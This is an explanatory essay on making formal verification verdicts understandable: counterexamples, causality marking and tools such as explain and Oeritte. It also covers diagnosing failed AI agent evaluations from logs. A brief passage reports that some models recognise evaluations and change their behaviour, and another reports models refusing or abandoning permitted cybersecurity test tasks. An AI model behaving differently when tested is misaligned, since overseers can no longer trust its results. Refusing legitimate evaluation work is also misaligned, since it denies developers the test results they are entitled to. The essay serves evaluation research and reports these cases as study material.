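# Explaining verification verdicts so engineers can trust and act on them

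## What a verdict says and leaves out

Formal verification checks hardware and software by mathematical reasoning rather than by trial runs. An engineer gives a tool a description of a system and a precise statement of what the system must do, and the tool returns a verdict of pass, fail or unknown. Chip designers use formal verification, as do some of the people who build railway signalling, spacecraft and the control logic of nuclear plants. Explaining a verdict means presenting the evidence behind it so that the engineer can decide what to do next.

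The software verifier ESBMC can report a failure as a list of several hundred variable assignments, which specialists can read but most software engineers cannot. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, cites user surveys that rank interpreting these reports as the main obstacle, ahead of installation, performance and licensing. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem with tests that report only pass or fail, though the evidence behind those verdicts is rather different.

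### What goes into a check

A check needs a property, a procedure and something to examine. It may examine the system itself, such as a program's source code, or a model, which is a simplified description of how the system behaves. *A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the design model, which engineers draw up in their own notation, from the verification model, which is a translation that a tool can read. The property is a precise statement that the system must satisfy, and it is usually translated from a sentence in a requirements document. Either translation can introduce errors, and the tool works only on the translated versions.

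The procedure is often a model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a system model for one that breaks the property. This exhaustive search distinguishes it from testing, which can show that errors are present but never that they are absent (Baier and Katoen, 2013, *Introduction to Model Checking*). It also takes a lot of computation, because even small models can have many states. In *Model-Based Verification*, Lewis, Comella-Dorda and colleagues (2001) calculate that four state machines, each with three variables that can take five values, have about 250 million combined states. In *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, Pakonen describes control logic from the nuclear field that has only 60 blocks but 5.4 × 10¹⁸ reachable states.

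A trace is a record of the values of a system's variables, step by step, in one run. A trace that breaks the property is a counterexample. Since properties concern whole runs, they need words for time. "Always" means at every step, "next" means at the following step, and "eventually" means at this step or some later one, however late. One of Pakonen's requirements is that a signal ACT shall be set if a value VAR drops below 10. As a property it becomes: always, if VAR is above 10 now and below 10 at the next step, then ACT is on at the next step. (As written, the property does not cover a fall from exactly 10, which the English sentence does.)

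### A controller with one stored bit

A very small circuit is enough to show how all this works. A controller takes in requests and acknowledges each one when a receiver is ready. It has two inputs, req (a request is arriving) and ready (the receiver can take it), a stored bit p (a request is pending) and an output a (acknowledge). Three rules fix its behaviour:

- C1: p is false at the start.
- C2: the next p is "req, or (p and not a)".
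- C3: a is "p and ready".

The inputs are free, so req and ready may take any values at any step. The engineer wants two properties, in which "whenever" stands for "always, if":

- P1: whenever a, then p.
- P2: whenever p, then a now or within the next two steps.

P1 forbids the controller to acknowledge a request that does not exist. P2 puts a limit on how long a request can wait.

Many model checkers use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. The tool writes out the system's rules for some number of steps, adds a constraint that the property is broken, and runs the solver. If the constraints are satisfiable, the solution is a counterexample and the verdict is fail, even though "satisfiable" sounds like good news. If the constraints contradict one another, no run of that length breaks the property.

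For P1 the added constraint is that a is true and p is false at some step. C3 makes that impossible at any step, and P1 passes. For P2 the added constraint is that p is true at some step while a is false at that step and at the two after it. The solver finds a solution four steps long:

| Step | req | ready | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
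| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |

A request arrives at step 0, the receiver is never ready, and the request is still pending at step 3. P2 fails.

### After a fail

A fail is proof that at least one run of the model breaks the property. It leaves open where the mistake lies. Lewis and colleagues name three places to look, the property (they call it the claim), the model and the system, and add that more than one can be wrong at once. With the trace above in hand, the engineer can do one of four things:

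- Fix the system. If two steps really is the limit, the design is wrong, because the receiver can hold up an acknowledgement for ever. Changing C3 to "a is p" would cure that, at the price of acknowledging requests that the receiver cannot yet take.
- Fix the property. Perhaps the requirement was only that a pending request gets its acknowledgement as soon as the receiver is ready. "Whenever p and ready, then a" expresses that, and it passes. Weakening P2 to "whenever p, then eventually a" would not help, since ready may stay false for ever.
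- Fix the model or its assumptions. If the real receiver is never unready for more than two steps in a row, the model allows runs that cannot happen. With that assumption added P2 passes, and the pass is good for as long as the receiver behaves.
- Accept the result. The violation may be real but tolerable, or too improbable to matter. In the counterexample to Pakonen's property, VAR falls from above 10 to below 8 within a single processing cycle, which Pakonen calls highly unlikely in the original plant. Model checkers of this sort take no account of likelihood, so somebody who knows the plant has to judge.

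Lewis and colleagues advise suspecting the property first, then the model, and then the system. Their traffic light example shows why an engineer should suspect the model before the system. An engineer simplifies the light to two states, red and go, and allows go to follow go. The property "always, eventually red" then fails on a run that stays in go forever, which the original light could never do. An engineer can find the cause by eye in a trace of four steps and four variables. Longer traces need counterexample analysis, which looks for the values that caused the failure.

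### After a pass

A pass on P1 covers every possible sequence of requests and ready signals, which no amount of testing could do. Engineers usually accept it and go on to the next property. But unlike a fail, a pass comes without a trace for the engineer to inspect, so it is arguably more worrying.

Lewis and colleagues insist that a positive result needs validating too, because the property may not express what the users wanted and the model may not match the system. The list of properties may also be incomplete. If the receiver is well behaved, the controller passes both P1 and P2, but no property covers a second request that arrives while the first is still waiting. In that case C2 leaves p true, and the two requests get only one acknowledgement.

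P1 could also pass vacuously, meaning that it had nothing to test. This would happen if a wiring mistake held ready at false, since a would never come on. The verdict also doesn't show which of C1, C2 and C3 the proof needed. To find out, engineers use unsat cores, which are subsets of the constraints that already contradict one another. In each of these cases, the possible remedies are the same as after a fail, and the right one is usually a better property or a better model.

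Some passes cover only a limited number of clock cycles. In SymbiYosys, a hardware verification tool, a bounded check covers 20 cycles by default, according to YosysHQ's *Reference for .sby file format*. A bounded check of P2 over three cycles would pass, because the shortest counterexample takes four.

The tool itself may also have got the answer wrong. Anyone can recheck a fail by replaying the trace, but a pass is harder to check because it depends on an "unsatisfiable" answer. *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the French computing laboratory CRIL's results page for a 2026 solver competition, explains that a separate program confirms every "satisfiable" answer, while the only test of an "unsatisfiable" answer is that no other solver found a solution. The page calls such "unsatisfiable" answers "not reliable".

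The remedy is a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can use to recheck a verdict. *SMT Solver Outputs*, the guide to the widely used solver cvc5, describes one form, a proof that leads step by step from the constraints to the contradiction. The annual software verification competition uses certificates for whole programs, which it calls witnesses. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), a tool earns two points for a correct pass and one for a correct fail, and loses 32 for a wrong pass and 16 for a false alarm. Those weights seem to me to reflect the stakes fairly well.

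Certificates are not yet available for every kind of program. The competition had no supported format for the evidence behind a pass on programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, among others, so the organisers counted a pass as correct whenever it matched the answer they expected. Engineers can't do the same for their own code because they have no expected answer to compare with.

### After an unknown

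Unknown means that the tool stopped without deciding. In cvc5, this happens mainly because the solver's method may be unable to settle every problem of that kind, or because the solver may have run out of time or memory. Unknown verdicts are common on realistic problems. In the benchmark that *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses, 39% of cases stayed undetermined, mainly because the calculations were too complex.

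A third reason comes from proof by induction, which tools use to prove properties beyond a fixed number of cycles. YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* describe its two steps. The tool checks that the property holds for a set number of cycles after a reset, and then that whenever it has held for that many cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. If the second step fails, the tool produces a trace that need not start from a reset, and the real circuit may never reach the state where that trace begins. The trace shows only that this proof failed, even though it looks like a counterexample.

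When the verdict is unknown, the engineer can allow more time, split the property into easier ones, or simplify the model, which risks another problem like the one in the traffic light example. The engineer can also accept the unknown verdict, but then the assurance has to come from testing or review because the tool has supplied none.

### The counterparts in AI

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI system, with a grader that scores the results. The grader may be a program that runs unit tests, another AI model with a written rubric, or a person. The log, or transcript, is the full record of an AI agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs in a run, and it serves as a trace. Guardrails and monitors check systems in use. A guardrail, such as a filter that stops a refund above a set amount, checks an AI system's input or output before anything uses it. A monitor is a program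 that watches a running system and reports or blocks violations.

The main difference is that a model checker covers every behaviour of its model, while an AI evaluation samples some behaviours of the system itself. Suppose an engineer tested the controller by sampling, with a receiver that is randomly unready at one step in a hundred. A request breaks P2 only if the receiver is unready three times in a row, which happens to about one request in a million. A test with a thousand requests would miss the fault 999 times out of 1,000, whereas the solver would find it if even one bad run exists. However, sampling also gives an estimate of how often things go wrong, and it doesn't require a model. Not requiring a model matters for large language models, because nobody can write down rules for them as short as C1 to C3.

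AI systems also give different outputs on different runs of the same task, so one pass is weak evidence of reliability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The test tasks may also differ from real use, and adding more of them would not fix this if models can recognise them as tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell an evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit.

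The grader is another source of error. Logic determines whether a trace breaks P2, but graders make mistakes, both false passes and false failures. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce scientific results. A researcher found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), the model scored 95%. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the over-strict grading led to a 17% underestimate of what the model could do.

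Passes can also mislead. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the patch from the project's version history, and the score is the same either way. A developer with a failed evaluation therefore has much the same choices as the engineer with P2: change the AI system, the task, or the grader and test set-up, or accept the result. Unknown is the verdict most likely to be missing, because a grader that must choose between pass and fail can't give it. Anthropic recommends telling AI graders that they may answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide.

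## Finding the cause of a failed check

A counterexample trace contains only values, and most of them have nothing to do with the failure. The fault usually lies in a line of code or a rule of the model, so the trace doesn't show it. Kaleeswaran and colleagues, who reviewed 116 publications on explaining counterexamples, describe counterexamples as symptoms of faults. To diagnose the fault, an engineer confirms that the failure is real, shortens the trace, marks the values that matter, and locates the part of the system that produced them.

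### Confirming that the failure is real

Some counterexamples, like the one for the simplified traffic light, describe runs that the system could never perform. Many software model checkers work on an abstraction of the program, which keeps track of a few facts (whether x is less than y, say) and ignores exact values. The abstraction allows everything the real program can do, and some things it can't. *Explaining Abstract Counterexamples* (Chaki, Groce and Strichman, 2004) describes how tools deal with this. When the abstraction fails the check, the tool tests whether the real program can follow the counterexample's path. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious, so the tool adds facts to the abstraction to rule it out and checks again. This loop may never end, because the general problem is undecidable.

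If an engineer wrote the model by hand, the tool has no real program to compare it with, so a person has to make the comparison. Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Oeritte* reproducing the scenario on the actual hardware or in a simulation, or checking the design documents. For P2, suppose the engineer does this and finds that the real receiver can be unready for three steps in a row, so the failure is real.

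People can also misjudge where a failure occurs. Kaleeswaran and colleagues cite a railway project whose developers decided against animating their counterexamples. The animation would have shown two trains on the same stretch of track, and viewers would have mistaken that moment for the error. The developers used plain-language sentences instead.

### Shortening the trace

Reducing the number of steps or values in a counterexample trace makes it simpler. To minimize steps, a model checker can search breadth-first, examining all runs of one length before any longer ones, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one. A depth-first search follows one run as far as it goes and may return a counterexample with many unnecessary steps.

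To remove values, the tool leaves some of them open and uses the solver to check whether the failure still occurs whatever they are. If it does, those values are irrelevant. Kaleeswaran and colleagues consider Brute Force Lifting the most effective method of this type because it can eliminate several variables with one call to the solver.

The counterexample to P2 already has the minimum of four steps. It has eight input values (req and ready at steps 0 to 3), but an engineer can ignore ready at step 0 and req at steps 1, 2 and 3. Whatever values these take, the request from step 0 is pending at step 1 and still has no acknowledgement at step 3. That leaves req at step 0 and ready at steps 1, 2 and 3.

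Shortening counterexamples seems to help. In one experiment the review describes, 17 developers spent longer on the original counterexamples than on the reduced ones. But even a very short trace can be unreadable. One of the nuclear examples below has three steps and 375 variables.

### Four causes of one failure

An obvious test for a cause is to change one input value, let the rules recompute everything else, and see whether the failure goes away. For P2, four of the eight input values pass this test:

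| Change to one input | Other values that change as a result | Total changes |
|---|---|---|
| ready at 3 becomes true | a at 3 | 2 |
| ready at 2 becomes true | a at 2, p at 3 | 3 |
| ready at 1 becomes true | a at 1, p at 2 and 3 | 4 |
| req at 0 becomes false | p at 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

These are the same four values that remained after the shortening. Together they are enough to produce the failure, and each is necessary for it. Causes are rarely this clear in larger traces, where several values may each be enough to cause the failure on their own, so that changing only one of them doesn't prevent it. Methods of explaining counterexamples differ mainly in how they handle such cases and in whether they use the system's rules or only the trace.

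### Comparison with the nearest passing run

Programmers with a failing run often look for a similar run that works and compare the two. The more alike the runs are, the fewer irrelevant differences the programmer has to read through. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics*, Groce uses a solver to construct the passing run closest to the failing one.

The method applies to programs in the language C and builds on CBMC, a model checker that unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and gives every assignment in the program a variable of its own. Every run then consists of values for the same list of variables. The distance between runs x and y is a simple count:

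d(x, y) = the number of variables whose values differ between x and y

Groce's tool, explain, takes the constraints that describe the program and adds the requirement that the property holds. It then uses a solver to find the solution closest to the counterexample. Slicing then removes differences between the two that don't affect the property, and the tool highlights the lines of code that produce the remaining differences.

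In the controller example, the distance is the number of values that differ out of 16 (four variables at four steps), and the last column of the table gives it for each change. The nearest passing run differs only in `ready` and `a` at step 3, so its distance is 2. From this run, the engineer would correctly conclude that the check would have passed if the receiver had been ready at step 3, but it would also have passed if the receiver had been ready at step 1 or step 2. An earlier change has more time to affect later values, so the nearest passing run tends to be the one that changes as late as possible. An engineer who trusted the explanation might look for something that happened at step 3, even though the receiver had been unready from the start.

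Under the theory behind the method, all four values are causes. Groce adapts the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which a cause is something that makes a difference. In a failing run x, the failure depends on a fact c if some passing run without c is closer to x than every failing run without c. Each of the four values meets this definition, because no four-step run of the controller can break P2 without all of them. The value of req at step 1 does not meet it, because switching req on there gives a run at a distance of 1 that still fails, while the closest passing run with that change is at a distance of 3. However, somebody has to supply each candidate before the tool can test it, and the search for the nearest passing run supplies only one. Groce does prove that the differences the search finds, taken together, count as a cause.

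Many passing runs may also tie for the smallest distance, and the solver returns any one of them. Groce's first example is a short program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers. One faulty line stores a new smallest number in the variable meant for the largest. In the counterexample, the second number is the smallest, which triggers the fault. The tool finds a passing run in which the third number is changed to 0 and becomes the smallest, a case the program handles correctly. Four values differ between the runs, and none comes from the faulty line.

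One of the four comes from an assignment that neither run executes. Chaki and colleagues see this as a weakness of the original metric, which compares values from every possible path through the program. Their version matches up the steps the two runs actually take and expresses differences as facts about the variables instead of numbers. On the same program, the closest passing run skips the faulty line, and the explanation is that "most < least" has changed to "least <= most". I would much rather debug from that explanation than from a ten-digit number changing to 0.

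### The collision-avoidance example

The best-known demonstration of the method uses TCAS, the system that detects conflicts between aircraft and advises pilots how to resolve them. In *Understanding Counterexamples with explain*, Groce, Kroening and Lerda run CBMC on a faulty version of one TCAS component and get a counterexample that passes through 112 states.

The broken property requires a variable called PrB to be false whenever certain conditions on the aircraft's separation and altitude hold. In the counterexample, the conditions hold but PrB is true. The tool's first explanation changed one input, the downward separation, so that the conditions no longer held. That satisfies the property, much as cancelling the request satisfies P2, but it doesn't help explain why PrB was true.

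Groce and colleagues added one line that made the tool assume that the conditions hold, and ran it again. The nearest passing run now had to make PrB false. Its separation was 1,792, compared with 500 in the failing run, and the first highlighted line tested whether the separation was greater than a threshold. The threshold was 500 in both runs, so the failing run's separation was exactly equal to it, which suggested that ">" should have been ">=". They changed it, and the program passed.

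Groce tested the method on other faulty versions of the same 173-line program. There were 41, but the available properties could expose only five of them, apart from two simple array errors. Groce gave each explanation a score between 0 and 1, for the share of the program that a reader could skip by starting from the highlighted lines and working outwards:

| Starting point | Scores on the five faults |
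|---|---|
| The raw counterexample | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Sliced explanation, no added assumptions | 0 on four faults, 0.88 on one |
| Sliced explanation, with assumptions where needed | 0.88 to 0.93 |

Without guidance, the sliced explanations were usually worse than no explanation, because in four cases the slicing had removed the faulty line as irrelevant. One of the faults needed a second assumption because the nearest passing run had the collision-avoidance system switched off. The results with guidance are good, but the score is calculated as if the reader recognises a faulty line on sight, and the sample is only five faults in one small program.

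As a precaution, engineers should check whether each passing run does what the system is meant to do or merely avoids the situation the property is about. If it avoids the situation, they should add an assumption and try again.

Another option is to compare many runs instead of two. In *What Went Wrong*, Groce and Visser collect failing runs that reach the same error at the same place in the program, along with passing runs that go through that place safely. They look for steps that occur in every failing run and in no passing one. Their example is a program that tries to release a lock it doesn't hold. Two failing and two passing runs were enough to isolate three steps, in which the program skips taking the lock, reduces a counter anyway, and goes round the loop again. The line that reduces the counter is misplaced. This comparison finds nothing when failing and passing runs take the same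 steps with different data, so Groce and Visser also compare the relationships between variables in the two groups.

### Marking the values that broke the property

*Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, addresses a more modest problem, finding the cycle at which a property failed and which of its conditions was responsible. At IBM, the verification engineer who runs the model checker often did not design the circuit, and wants this information before handing the problem to the designer. Finding it requires only the trace and the property. IBM's verification platform, RuleBase PE, marks the relevant values with red dots whenever it displays a counterexample.

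The dots mark causes as the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined them. The simple test, whether the failure would have happened without the supposed cause, gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by the simple test her throw was not a cause.

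The same problem can arise in the controller. Suppose a second request arrives at step 1, the receiver is still never ready, and the trace runs to step 4. If we cancel either the request at step 0 or the one at step 1, the other waits too long, so the check still fails. Neither request is then a cause by the simple test, which is absurd.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to allow a contingency, meaning a change to some of the other values. Beer and colleagues adapt it to traces in two stages:

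- A value is critical if switching it alone means that the trace no longer breaks the property.
- A value is a cause if there is some set of other values that can be switched, with the property still failing, after which this value becomes critical.

The set may contain only values that count against the property, such as a signal that is off where the property needs it on. Cancelling the request at step 0 makes the request at step 1 critical, and vice versa, so both requests are causes.

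A newer definition of a cause keeps the two requests together. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), a paper on the same kind of property, attributes it to Meng and Alrajeh. Under this definition, a cause is a set of values that makes the trace pass when all of them are switched, but not when only some are. Among the controller's inputs, the two requests together form one cause, while ready at step 2 and ready at step 3 are each a cause on their own. Grouping the requests shows that cancelling one is useless without cancelling the other, which separate dots do not show.

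Finding the exact set of causes in Beer and colleagues' sense is NP-complete, so the time could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. RuleBase PE uses a faster approximation that works through the property piece by piece. For P2 on the original trace, it goes as follows:

1. "Always" sends the algorithm to the first step at which the rest of the property fails. That is step 1.
2. At step 1 the property demands that p is off, or that a is on at step 1, 2 or 3. All four alternatives fail, so the algorithm examines all four.
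3. Each alternative is a single value, which gets a dot.

The dots go on p at step 1 and on a at steps 1, 2 and 3. The engineer can see which pending request failed and the three steps at which an acknowledgement would have prevented the failure. This is more balanced than the nearest passing run because the dots mark every missed opportunity equally.

Neither req nor ready has a dot, because neither appears in P2. The algorithm doesn't use C1, C2 or C3, so it may evaluate a case where p is off at step 1 even though a request arrived at step 0, which C2 forbids. The dots show only where the trace conflicts with the property, so anyone who reads them as the source of the fault will be misled.

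The dots also cover only the first failure. In the trace with two requests, they would be in the same four places, and nothing would show that the second request failed too. Beer and colleagues think users care most about the first failure, and say that a small change to the algorithm would mark the others. The approximation also occasionally marks too much. For the property "x until (y until z)", on a trace where x is on at step 0 and everything else is off, it marks y at step 0, which is not a cause by the exact definition. It found exactly the right set for the three properties from real specifications that Beer and colleagues report.

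Most of these runs took a second or two, though one property took 70 seconds on a trace of 1,000 cycles. Because the method needs no access to the model, it works with any model checker and on traces from ordinary simulation. The evidence that it saves engineers time is weaker. Beer and colleagues report favourable user feedback and a substantial speed-up in practice, but give no measurements of the speed-up.

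### Tracing a value back through the design

Control logic for nuclear plants is often a function block diagram, in which blocks such as AND, OR and DELAY pass signals along wires. Oeritte is an open-source tool that explains counterexamples on such diagrams. It first marks values in the property, using an extension of the IBM method. When the engineer clicks on a marked value, the tool traces it back through the blocks to the system's inputs.

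Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Visual counterexample explanation for model checking with OERITTE*, give the rule for each type of block:

- AND: if the output is true, all inputs are responsible. If it is false, only the false inputs are.
- OR: if the output is false, all inputs are responsible. If it is true, only the true inputs are.
- DELAY: the input at the previous step is responsible.
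- CHOICE, which works like a chain of "if" statements: the conditions up to the first one that holds are responsible, along with the value it selects.
- For other blocks, such as arithmetic, all inputs are responsible.

In the controller, C3 is an AND block with inputs p and ready. At step 3 its output a is false, p is true and ready is false, so the trail leads to ready at step 3. Likewise, the trails from a at steps 1 and 2 lead to ready at those same steps. The remaining dot was on p at step 1. C2 is an OR block followed by a delay, so the trail from p goes back to step 0, where the only true input of the OR is req.

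The four dots are now the four causes from the table. The engineer can also see the route from each cause to the failure, and three of the four routes go through C3. This suggests C3 is the place to make a repair, if the fault is in the design.

Real diagrams take more work. The 2020 paper describes a fault that model checking revealed in a Finnish nuclear project. An operator selects mode A or mode B, and if a signal c comes on while mode A is active, the logic switches to mode B. The two modes must not both be active for two cycles in a row, but in the counterexample they were. When the analyst clicked on mode B, almost every wire in the diagram lit up. The memory block for mode B had switched on at step 1 and never reset. The analyst clicked on its reset input at two different steps and found that signal c was blocking the reset at step 2, and that the command for mode A had gone by step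 3. The fault therefore needed a very short command, arriving exactly one cycle before c went off. The analyst must still judge whether an operator could give the command at that moment, and so whether the failure is real.

In the 2021 paper, Ovsiannikova and colleagues tried a larger example, a fictitious implementation of the protection system for an American reactor design. The property required the command that drops the control rods to switch off when a safety criterion held and the operator pressed reset. In the counterexample, which has three steps and 375 variables, the operator pressed reset at step 2 but the command stayed on. The useful clue was that the trail back from the command at step 2 did not include the reset at step 2, although under the property, the reset should have made a difference. Further back, the trail led to a memory block that earlier signals had locked in its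 active state.

Both examples are demonstrations by the tool's developers, who know how to read its output. The method can mislead people without that knowledge.

Oeritte marks values that are sufficient for a result, but changing one of them may not change the result. If both inputs of an AND block are false, each is enough to make the output false, so the tool marks both. An engineer who corrects only one of them will still get a false output.

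The tool also looks at one block at a time, so it can misidentify the cause of a failure. If a signal x and its negation both feed an AND block, the wiring makes the output always false, but the tool traces it to the current value of x.

Blocks that count their true inputs cause a milder problem, which is that they add irrelevant material to the explanation. The tool marks every input and traces each one back, even when only some of them matter. For example, if a later block only checks that the total is at most six, and the total is four, only the false inputs matter, because the outcome would change only if enough of them became true.

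### Findings and gaps in 116 publications

Kaleeswaran and colleagues' review covers work from 2000 to early 2021, most of it about presentation. Of the 116 publications, 54 use diagrams, 35 present an edited trace, 17 use text, and ten use tables, with or without diagrams. Publications that process the counterexample before displaying it also number 54. Of these, 38 make it smaller, nine produce passing runs for comparison, and seven produce several counterexamples. Only eight publications, including the one on IBM's red dots, add further information such as marks on the causes.

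Explanations often use a different notation from the one the engineer used. This happened in 60 of the 81 publications that convert the counterexample into a diagram, text or table, and 34 of those had no reference back to the original design. Without that reference, the engineer has to work out which part of the design the explanation describes, which is a large part of what the explanation was meant to show.

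The review found several gaps:

- Real-time systems. One publication dealt with properties that involve real-time limits, such as a response within five milliseconds. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) has since taken up properties of this kind.
- Liveness. Properties which require that something good eventually happens were the sole subject of 11% of the publications, against 38% for properties which require that something bad never happens. (The rest covered both.) A failure of the first sort is harder to point to, because the counterexample is a loop in which the good thing never comes.
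- Non-specialists. Most methods assume some knowledge of formal verification. The reviewers recommend plain-language text for everybody else, which language models can now produce in quantity.
- Shared tools. No explanation framework appeared in more than four publications, and those that recurred mostly did so in the work of the same research groups.

The largest gap is in testing with users. Of the 97 publications that evaluated their method, 85 applied it to one or more examples, 38 used industrial applications, either new or from earlier work, and only six included a user study. A later study with engineers at Bosch adds to that evidence, but for most of these methods nobody has measured whether engineers find the fault sooner with the explanation than with the raw trace.

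## Finding the cause of a failed AI evaluation

An AI agent can fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because a tool broke, the model refused, the instructions didn't specify the form of the answer, or the grader made a mistake. The score is the same in every case. Developers need to find the cause before acting on the result, because a lack of ability is a reason to improve or replace the model, while the other causes mostly call for fixing the test.

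### What a log must contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide the contents of a log into three parts:

- Inputs: everything the agent receives before it acts, including the task instructions, the system prompt, the tools and the conditions for stopping.
- Execution: the model's messages and reasoning at each step, its tool calls, and the results and error messages that come back.
- Outputs: the final answer and its grading, including what the grader received, the rubric it followed and its decision.

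If part of a log is missing, the cause of a failure can be impossible to find. On CORE-Bench, for example, nobody could have spotted the over-strict grading from a log that left out the expected answers. Logs also need error messages. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) warns about rate limits, which cap how many requests a model's provider will accept. If an agent hits the limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the evaluation records a wrong answer.

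Kirgis and colleagues also set out four principles for analysing logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. It may test whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The purpose determines how much evidence the developer needs. A single confirmed case of an agent deleting a database is worth knowing about, but an estimate of how often broken tools cause failures needs an accurate count.
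2. Confirm that the log contains what this purpose requires.
3. Write a rubric, meaning a step-by-step procedure in plain language for labelling a log, and compare its labels with human ones on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Compare the labels with the outcomes. This starts with counting how often a label occurs in failed and in passed runs. A claim about causes needs an experiment.

### Broken tools and refusals

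Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise dealing with faults in the test environment first, because they distort any measurement of the model. They suggest starting with the logs most likely to reveal such faults: runs that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks whose results vary widely between attempts, and easy tasks failed by a model that solved harder ones. Engineers then have to turn the question "why did the agent fail?" into something a reader or a program can look for, such as the message "command not found" when a tool is missing.

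Refusals can be a less obvious cause of failure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one of AISI's evaluations, nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 logs. About 30% of the logs from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these logs, 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered through the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Each apology it submitted counted as an incorrect answer, so the pass rate didn't measure B4's ability on nearly a third of its attempts.

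Three other models worked on a task for a while and then stopped using their tools, said the task was impossible, or asked the user for help. UK AISI calls these soft refusals, but a model that has run out of ideas might behave the same way. The institute could not tell from its data which of these problems a different prompt would have fixed.

Searching for set phrases works on a model as repetitive as B4. Dubois and colleagues searched the logs of another cybersecurity test for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When they read the logs by hand, they found other clear refusals that used none of those words.

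### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service with 50 tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. They ran 13 models on it and measured pass^5, the probability that a model succeeds in all five of five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

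C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise. With eight successes in ten attempts it counts as 56/252, or 0.22. This is a demanding measure, but an airline would want its agent to get a cancellation right every time.

To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for those with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for those that the more capable models failed relatively often. (A better model should not do worse on a sound task.) They then gave two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the log of a failed run together with the policy and the expected answer. The judges followed a rubric that first rules out mistakes by the agent:

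1. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, the failure is its own.
2. If the agent ignored the customer's main requirements, the failure is its own.
3. Otherwise, look for a fault in the test. The expected answer may contradict the policy or the database, or the instructions may have several reasonable readings of which the answer key accepts only one.

Kirgis and colleagues checked every task by hand afterwards and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

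Dropping the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task test raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. These scores are equivalent to passing 10.4 of 50 tasks and 10 of 25, so the faulty tasks contributed the equivalent of 0.4 passed tasks, a pass^5 of 1.6%. The models had almost no chance on those tasks, so including them nearly halved the score.

The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. Because the rubric applied only to failed runs, it could not find faults that let an agent pass undeservedly. Some of the labels are also debatable, as a comparison with an earlier audit by Amazon researchers and with the two AI judges shows. Precision here is the share of flagged tasks that Kirgis and colleagues also judged faulty, and recall is the share of their 25 faulty tasks that the other audit flagged:

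| Audit | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | (reference) | (reference) |
| Amazon, by hand | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The two human audits disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks. The AI judges missed very few faulty tests but attributed failures to the test too often, so a developer who accepted their verdicts unchecked would have excused real failures. Their recall may also be overstated, since the human check came after the automated one.

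Even on sound tasks, models with similar scores can fail for different reasons. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Comparing failed runs with passed ones

For the much larger Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 label 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. The labels covered broken instructions, failed tool calls and environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package.

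| Benchmark and label | Share of failed runs | Share of passed runs |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, environmental barrier | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode, environmental barrier | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench, environmental barrier | 40% | 11% |
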